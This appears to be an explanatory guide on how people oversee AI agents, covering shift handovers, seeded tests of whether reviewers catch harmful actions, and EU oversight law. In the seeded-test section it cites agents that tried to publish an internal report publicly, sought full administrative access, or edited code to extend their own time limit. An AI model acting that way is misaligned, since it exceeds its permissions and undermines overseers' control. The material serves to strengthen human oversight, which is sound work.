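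The review concludes with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. Most of the studies compared one period with another, a design that would normally earn a low grade. The reviewers raised the grade partly because similar methods have worked in other fields, such as air travel, and because there are good theoretical reasons to expect a benefit. Nearly all the favourable evidence on patients comes from the people who developed I-PASS. Studies by others, often with stronger designs, were more likely to find no benefit, though many of these used less sensitive outcome measures and may have left out some of the training.

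The evidence for SBAR gets a low grade. An earlier review found significant improvements in five studies but no benefit in about a third of the studies it covered, and some of the studies looked at communication in general instead of handovers. It is also difficult to get people to use SBAR properly. Only classroom studies found large improvements in how closely people followed it, while studies on real wards found small to moderate ones.

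A German trial included in AHRQ's review comes closest to testing a list alone. Doctors in seven intensive care wards received brief instructions and a tablet with an extended version of SBAR, which included a read-back step. During the comparison periods, they used the same tablet with a list of less urgent matters, such as vaccination and insurance. This helped separate the effect of the list from that of having a new device and being in a study. Across 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and returns to intensive care did not differ significantly. Patients in the SBAR periods did have better organ failure scores in their first 24 hours, so the list may have had some effect.

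Surgeons at two American trauma centres introduced I-PASS mainly through a template in the electronic record, with instructions and reminders by email. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 of the written handovers. Eight of the nine items they checked for appeared more often 18 months after the change than before it. Rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not change significantly. The researchers checked whether each item was present, not whether it was accurate.

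Even getting people to fill in the template can be hard. A large hospital in Atlanta could not manage the full I-PASS programme, so it adopted only the headings and a template. Staff used the written form 45% of the time and stopped when the trial ended (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025, *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*). Yet 79% of survey respondents were satisfied with handovers during the trial. In interviews, staff complained that they had to complete the form for every patient, and some suspected that the night staff never read it. Many preferred the hospital's chat system because a colleague could reply.

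The same thing could easily happen to a team that reviews agents. If reviewers have to enter the same detail about every run and nobody responds to what they write, they will probably stop using the form.

### Letting software write part of the note

People might use a structured handover more if software filled in what the log already contains. Bishop and colleagues tested a way to do this with the students described earlier, who played a game about looking after patients and then wrote notes for a successor. The researchers built a pipeline, a fixed series of processing steps, to combine those notes with the game's log:

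1. It turns the log and the student's notes into short facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1".
2. It matches facts about the same person or item, including vague ones such as "someone to the north".
3. It labels each fact as supported by both sources, found in only one, or in conflict.
4. It removes facts that later events have overtaken. If Lily has received her medicine, the pipeline drops the earlier fact that she needs it.
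5. A language model writes the handover from what remains.

The researchers compared the resulting reports for 13 task states, one from each student's game. They measured a report's usefulness by how much searching it would save a successor, who needs to know where each patient is, what the patient needs and where to find it. They measured misinformation by how much searching the report's false statements would cause. Both measures are in units of effort based on the game's map and rules, and the table gives medians.

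| Report | Effort saved | Cost of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own notes | 159 | 136 |
| Pipeline, using the log alone | Less than with both sources | 0 |
| One request to a language model, using both sources | No significant difference from the pipeline | 180 |
| Pipeline, using both sources | 549 | 46 |

The full pipeline saved more than three times as much effort as the students' notes and contained about a third as much misinformation. When the same language model received both sources in a single request, its reports were about as useful but contained much more misinformation. It repeated the students' mistakes and invented facts that appeared in neither source.

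The main comparison used GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model. When the researchers switched to the newer GPT-5.6-terra, the pipeline lost its advantage. A single request did slightly better, scoring 203 on the combined measure used earlier, compared with 233 for the pipeline (lower is better). A team with a recent model may therefore not need the pipeline to get an accurate summary.

The labels could still help a new reviewer by showing which statements nobody has checked. The pipeline keeps them internally but doesn't print them in the finished report, so the experiment didn't test whether they help.

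No one used these reports to continue a game, and a real successor might misread a good report or recover quickly from a bad one. The researchers also deliberately left conversations out of the log, so the students' notes were more necessary than they might be for an agent whose messages are all recorded.

A short version of the handover that focused on unfinished tasks saved about as much effort as a longer one that covered everything. For agents, this suggests leaving out most of what has already gone well.

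Bishop and colleagues recommend that software reconstruct the current state and that people add their intentions, reasons and warnings. They want the software to keep the person's words intact and mark them as unverified.

### A worked handover for the database run

In this invented example of a handover, Mara is reviewing an agent that is halfway through moving an online shop to a new database. The agent has copied the records. At six it will switch the website to the new database, and then it will delete the old one. Tom takes over from Mara at half past five. Software fills in the handover's facts from the log, and Mara writes the rest.

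| Heading | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable. | Watcher. The agent is working normally, but it will switch the live website at 18:00, and its last step is irreversible. |
| Run summary | Going well, about halfway. Data copied and verified. | The agent has copied all 48 tables (log, 16:40). Row counts match in 46 of them (log, 16:48). Two differ slightly because of new orders (agent's explanation, unchecked). The backup of the old database failed (log, 14:55). Instruction to the agent, word for word: "Do not delete the old database until the data team confirms a good copy." (Mara, 15:10, still in force) |
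| Action list | Switch at 18:00. Backup confirmation to follow. | Tom: find out why the two tables differ by 17:50, or postpone the switch. Tom: phone Lena on the data team about a new backup by 18:30. Only Lena can confirm the copy. |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | Some errors since lunch, harmless. Use your judgement if anything comes up. | About 60 timeout errors since 12:40 (log). Mara opened five, and all came from a reporting tool that nobody needs today (Mara's judgement, the rest unread). If any come from the checkout, pause the agent. If orders fail after the switch, point the website back to the old database, and keep the new one because it will hold the latest orders. If Lena can't confirm a copy tonight, end the run without deleting anything. |
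| Synthesis by receiver | Tom ticks "read". | Tom restates the case, asks questions and accepts the run (log, 17:36). |

Tom's restatement might go like this:

> "The switch can go ahead at six if I can explain those two tables. The agent mustn't delete the old database unless Lena confirms a copy, and I'm the one phoning her. If the checkout starts failing, I pause the agent. What if Lena says the backup has finished, but she hasn't tried restoring it?"

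Mara replies that an untested backup doesn't count as a good copy, and adds this to the note. By asking a question that a form would not have included, Tom has found a gap in the better version, where "a good copy" could have meant a tested or an untested backup.

The poor version might pass a check for missing items because it has an entry under every heading. But "verified" hides the two tables that don't match, "harmless" hides the fact that Mara read only five of the 60 errors, and "Backup confirmation to follow" leaves out both the restriction and Tom's phone call.

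The better version keeps the instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person who can resolve it and a safe alternative. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, restoring these four things to damaged handovers eliminated forbidden actions. The readers in that experiment were AI agents, so the result only indirectly supports writing the note to Tom this way.

If possible, Mara should also set a permission rule that blocks the agent from deleting the old database, because the note protects it only if Tom reads and remembers the note.

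### What carries over to agents

The medical studies give good reason to expect that a list will make reviewers' notes more complete. This happened at all nine hospitals that Starmer and colleagues studied and in the surgical wards that Stenquist and colleagues examined. The effect doesn't depend on anything special about patients. The experience in Atlanta probably carries over too, since people who review agents are also busy and can tell when nobody reads their notes.

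Having the incoming reviewer restate the handover of a run would plausibly prevent mistakes, because they could misunderstand a restriction on an agent as easily as a restriction on a patient's treatment. But this is unproven. Studies of I-PASS in hospitals have not separated the effect of restating from the effects of the training and the other items, and there seems to be no test of restating with people reviewing agents.

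The 23% fall in errors does not apply to the review of AI agents. It measures the change in medical errors of every kind, not the share that reviewers caught, on wards where trained staff met face to face and worked together for months. An agent's log may also already contain much of what a doctor would have to remember. A team could test this by randomly assigning runs to either a structured handover or the log alone, and planting a fault that depends on something only the departing reviewer knew.

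### When a handover costs more than it saves

A spoken handover takes up two people's time. Let *t* be the minutes they talk and *r* the minutes of reading the log that this saves the newcomer. Let *p* be the chance that the departing reviewer passes on something important that the newcomer would otherwise miss, and *L* the minutes of work that missing it would cost. The handover is worthwhile if:

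2*t* < *r* + *p* × *L*

Suppose a routine run lasts 20 minutes and its handover takes 2.5 minutes, as it did for each patient in the nine hospitals. The handover uses five minutes of working time, because it occupies two people. If it saves the newcomer three minutes of working out what the run is for, *p* × *L* has to be more than two minutes for the handover to save time overall. If a mistake would take 20 minutes to repair, *p* has to be above 10%, which seems unlikely for routine work.

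For the database run, by contrast, even a ten-minute handover that saves only three minutes of reading is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.7%, or about 1 in 140. This assumes that losing the old database would mean 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of extra work.

Handing over ten short runs one by one would take 25 minutes, and most of them would finish in that time. It makes more sense to let them finish and to start no new ones in the last 20 minutes of a shift. Another option is to pause a run until its reviewer returns, if nobody needs the result overnight.

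The hospital staff whom Kapuria and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted written handovers only for patients who might get worse, needed follow-up or came with advice about what to expect. One pointed out that a night doctor may be covering 100 patients and needs to know which ones worried the day team. Stenquist and colleagues cite surgical trainees elsewhere who had no time for a full I-PASS handover on every stable patient.

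Deciding which cases are safe to skip is difficult. In the surgical wards, staff classified only 1.6% of patients as watchers, which the researchers think is too few. They also note that the three categories have no agreed definitions. Reviewers who are eager to finish their shift may likewise be too quick to call a run stable.

A run should get a full handover if it has an irreversible step ahead, a restriction still in force, an unanswered question, or a task that depends on another team. Software could check for these. Any reviewer should also be able to add a run that worries them to the full handover. Each remaining run needs only a line on a shared screen, with the name of the person now responsible.

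## Testing whether review still catches errors

A team with short queues and careful handovers may still not know whether its reviewers would stop a harmful action. Most of the figures it collects measure how much reviewing people do. Approval rates barely change even when reviewers miss every dangerous action, and people who miss a defect are usually confident that the work is right.

Counting refusals has the same weakness. Anthropic reports that at the payroll company Gusto, auto mode has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, and takes this as evidence that the check works. The check may well work, but one that blocked something at random in one session out of ten would produce the same figure.

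A seeded test avoids this problem because whoever plants the bad items knows the right answers in advance. The experiment with 1,053 testers was a seeded test, with one bad item planted per person.

### Doctors who signed without reading

Time records can at least expose the worst cases. In 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims where the test didn't match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the rejections in batches.

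At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. The doctors cannot have studied the patients' records, so their signatures added almost nothing to the software's decision. The software may have matched the codes correctly, so the rejections weren't necessarily wrong, but the doctors had little chance of noticing any mistake it made.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. Patients sued in federal court in California. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge was deciding whether the complaint was strong enough to continue, not whether Cigna broke the law.

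A very short review time can show that nobody read an item, but a long review may still have been careless.

### How airports test their staff

Airport security has the longest experience with seeded tests. Screeners who check X-ray images of baggage almost never see a real bomb, so the software sometimes adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software shows a message that it was a test and removes the false weapon, and the screener inspects the bag again. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early American system that, when a screener missed a false weapon, stopped the conveyor belt and displayed a message to search the bag.

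Airports typically add false weapons to 1% to 4% of bags. At many European airports, screeners who catch too few must take extra training and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared these scores with the results of covert tests. The scores came from 1.2 million false weapons shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. In the 1,184 covert tests, people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray machine in their bags. Screeners who caught more of the false weapons also tended to catch more of the real items, so the scores do reflect skill.

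But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the false weapons. A catch rate measured with seeded errors therefore probably overstates the share of real errors that reviewers catch. It is more useful for comparing two shifts, or the same team before and after a change, than for estimating how many real errors get through.

### Setting up a test for agents

A team that reviews agents could adapt the airport method as follows.

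1. Choose realistic bad items, preferably from the company's own incidents. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another was asked to set up read-only access to billing and reached for a role with full administrative control. Passi and Singh mention an agent that ran out of time on an experiment and tried to edit the code to extend its own limit. Each is harder to spot than a command to delete everything, because the agent has an understandable reason for it.
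2. Make the items harmless. For an approval prompt, change only the text on the screen, so that clicking "allow" runs nothing dangerous. For finished work, plant the fault in a copy and block that copy from release. Keep a list of the seeds, so that a reviewer who raises the alarm doesn't set off a real emergency response.
3. Add some harmless items that look suspicious, such as a command that deletes a temporary folder. A reviewer who refuses anything containing the word "delete" will catch many of the seeds, and these items reveal the cost.
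4. Decide the positions at random before the shift begins. Include the first few minutes, the last hour and the period just after a handover.
5. For each item, record whether the reviewer stopped it, how long they took, how many items they had already seen, and how long they had been working.
6. Tell the reviewer afterwards, and show them what they missed.

Reviewers should know that the test exists, as the screeners in the airport study did, but not which items are seeds. If the company trains its agents on people's approvals, it should keep the seeds out of the training data.

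Testing a handover requires a separate seed, one that the reviewer can catch only by knowing what was handed over. In the earlier example, Mara told Tom that the agent must not delete the old database until Lena confirmed a good copy. An hour later, the test could show Tom a simulated request to delete it, before Lena has confirmed anything. If Tom approves, the restriction was lost somewhere between Mara's note and his decision.

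The test result also depends on where the seeds enter the process. If a filter sends 80% of bad actions to the reviewer, who stops 60% of those, the whole process catches 48%. Measuring that 48% requires placing seeds before the filter, because seeds placed directly in the reviewer's queue would show only the 60%.

### How many seeds are enough

A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors in a test could still have a miss rate well above zero. Someone who misses one error in ten has a 12% chance of catching 20 in a row.

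If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* seeds is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Seeds, all caught | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, or 15% for 20 seeds and 5% for 60. It applies only to errors like the ones in the test. A reviewer who catches 60 attempts to delete files may still not notice a program that ignores refunds.

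Collecting enough seeds takes time. If 2% of items are seeds, a reviewer who answers 150 prompts a day sees three seeds a day and reaches 60 in 20 working days. A reviewer who checks 30 pieces of finished work a day would need 100 working days. Pooling a team's results is faster, but the result describes the team and could hide one person who misses nearly everything.

Ranking individuals takes more seeds still. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needs about 100 for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between people's scores comes from real differences and the rest from chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has:

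new reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Reaching 0.8 instead of 0.7 therefore takes about 170 seeds, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. At three seeds a day, 170 would take more than 11 weeks. Most teams would do better to use the results to judge the review process than to rank individual reviewers.

### Comparing early items with late ones

To find out whether attention fades, a team can compare the catch rate for seeds near the start of a session with the rate for similar seeds near the end. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 early seeds and 65 of 100 late ones, a drop of 15 percentage points. If *a* and *b* are the two catch rates and each group has *n* seeds, the margin of error is roughly:

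1.96 × √[(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) ÷ *n*]

The margin of error here is 12 points, so the true drop is probably between 3 and 27 points. With only 20 seeds in each group and the same catch rates, the margin would be 27 points, so the reviewers might even have improved. Each reviewer should see the same number of early and late seeds. Otherwise, a difference between reviewers could look like a change over time.

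Reviewers may also start missing more errors sooner than a manager expects. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of how often airport screeners caught false weapons. When the workload was high, the catch rate began to fall after ten minutes, and then fell faster as the shift went on. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually moved to another position after about 20 minutes. A test that compares the morning with the afternoon could miss a decline that starts again after every break.

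To measure the effect of handovers, the team should compare the catch rate for seeded errors shown just after a handover with the rate for those shown at the same time of day when the reviewer didn't change. Handovers often come at the end of a busy shift, so a low catch rate afterwards might be caused by a backlog instead of lost information.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People who search for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, even if each example is no harder to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It is a serious problem for people reviewing agents, who may see hundreds of harmless actions for every bad one.

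Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, ran a seeded test in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old breast X-rays, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted X-ray. The planted X-rays raised the share showing cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours, in which half the X-rays showed cancer.

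| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Study session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

In normal work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six radiologists in the later session spotted seven of those 15, so those seven were visible to people who expected to find cancers.

The two settings differed in other ways. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, and they were probably interrupted less. The researchers argue that people would be expected to try harder with what seem to be real patients, which would have made the difference between the settings smaller. The researchers could not run a fairer comparison, because radiologists would notice if half their ordinary patients had cancer.

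Most of the effect seems to come from people becoming less willing to raise an alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they were not consistently worse at telling targets from harmless items. The shifts tended to be larger in the smaller studies, so the average may be too high.

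For agents, this means that reviewers miss a larger share of harmful actions as agents improve. Suppose an agent goes from ten harmful actions in 1,000 to one, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 12% to 30%. The number of harmful actions that get through still falls, from 1.2 to 0.3 per 1,000 actions, but each one is 2.5 times as likely to pass. Passi and Singh warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

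### Whether seeds correct the effect

Seeds make bad items more common, so they might make reviewers more alert as well as test them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 seeds to 250 ordinary searches helped them find more of the real Ts, with no detectable increase in false alarms.

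The benefit depended on what the seeds looked like. In another experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When every seed was a T, they found more real Ts but no more real Os. In a version that tracked eye movements, people looked first at shapes that resembled the more common kind of seed. A team that plants only dangerous deletions may therefore train its reviewers to look for deletions without making them more likely to notice a leaked password.

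These were simple letters, and a reviewer who reads an agent's log isn't scanning for a shape. Becker and colleagues think varied examples of one broad category, such as weapons, might help people find others in it, but they haven't tested this.

The seeds were also so common that, together with the real targets, they put something to find in a quarter of all searches. To reach that share with agents that rarely do harm, a team would have to add about one seed for every three real items, increasing reviewers' workload by a third. Evans and colleagues seeded only 1% of cases and expected this to be too rare to change how radiologists behaved. A rate of 1% or 2% may be enough to measure reviewers without making them much more alert.

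Greatly raising the rate of seeds may not help either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of using the same amount of labour. Either two people read every image, or one person read each image along with added seeds, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of the two experiments, the seeds increased both catches and false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that people became better at telling targets from harmless items. Only 14 volunteers did the initial searching, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but Chen and Howe decided against recommending a trial in hospitals.

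Telling people about the seeds they had missed made the seeds more useful in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, particularly for the less common kind. But in the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every item was associated with a stronger low-prevalence effect, likely because most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A review tool should probably report missed seeds and give no feedback on harmless items.

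People may also learn to recognise the seeds themselves. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of a sample of false weapons looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that weapons at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so they made screeners' results look slightly better but did not make the test worthless.

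In the study by Buser and colleagues, catch rates at the airport rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had memorised the test images. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images once the average catch rate approaches 90%.

They also warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no false weapon. A reviewer of agents could make the same mistake. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and 2% of items are seeded tests, about 20 of every 21 bad items will be tests. A reviewer who refuses a command and learns that it wasn't a test might feel reassured, when they should investigate.

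Airports therefore also use covert tests with real objects. A company could similarly let an agent make a real mistake in an isolated copy of its systems. The log, files and final report would then fit together as they would in a genuine failure.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and stop it. The design should also help them stay aware that they may be tempted to trust the system too much. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

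Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and education, so this duty doesn't cover most agents that write code.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus move the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

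Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention seeded tests. A company could install a stop button and appoint a trained reviewer without finding out whether that person notices faults. Results from a seeded test would be much better evidence that oversight is effective than a record of who clicked "approve".

### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers answer faster than anyone could read the item | Plant seeds in that queue. If people catch almost none, stop counting their approval as a safeguard |
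| Nobody has refused anything for weeks | Don't assume that the agents are safe or that the reviewers are careless. Run a seeded test to find out |
| The catch rate falls late in a session | Put the riskiest items first and add breaks, with enough staff to keep the load per person steady |
| Misses cluster after handovers | Check whether restrictions survive in the notes, and have the new reviewer restate them |
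| Reviewers catch nearly every seed | Replace the easiest seeds and run a covert test |
| Catches and false alarms rise together | Show reviewers better evidence, since they may only be refusing more |
| Almost everyone misses the same kind of fault | Add an automated test or a fixed rule for it before adding another reviewer |
| Reviewers do well on seeds, but real incidents still get through | Build new seeds from those incidents, and place some before the filter |
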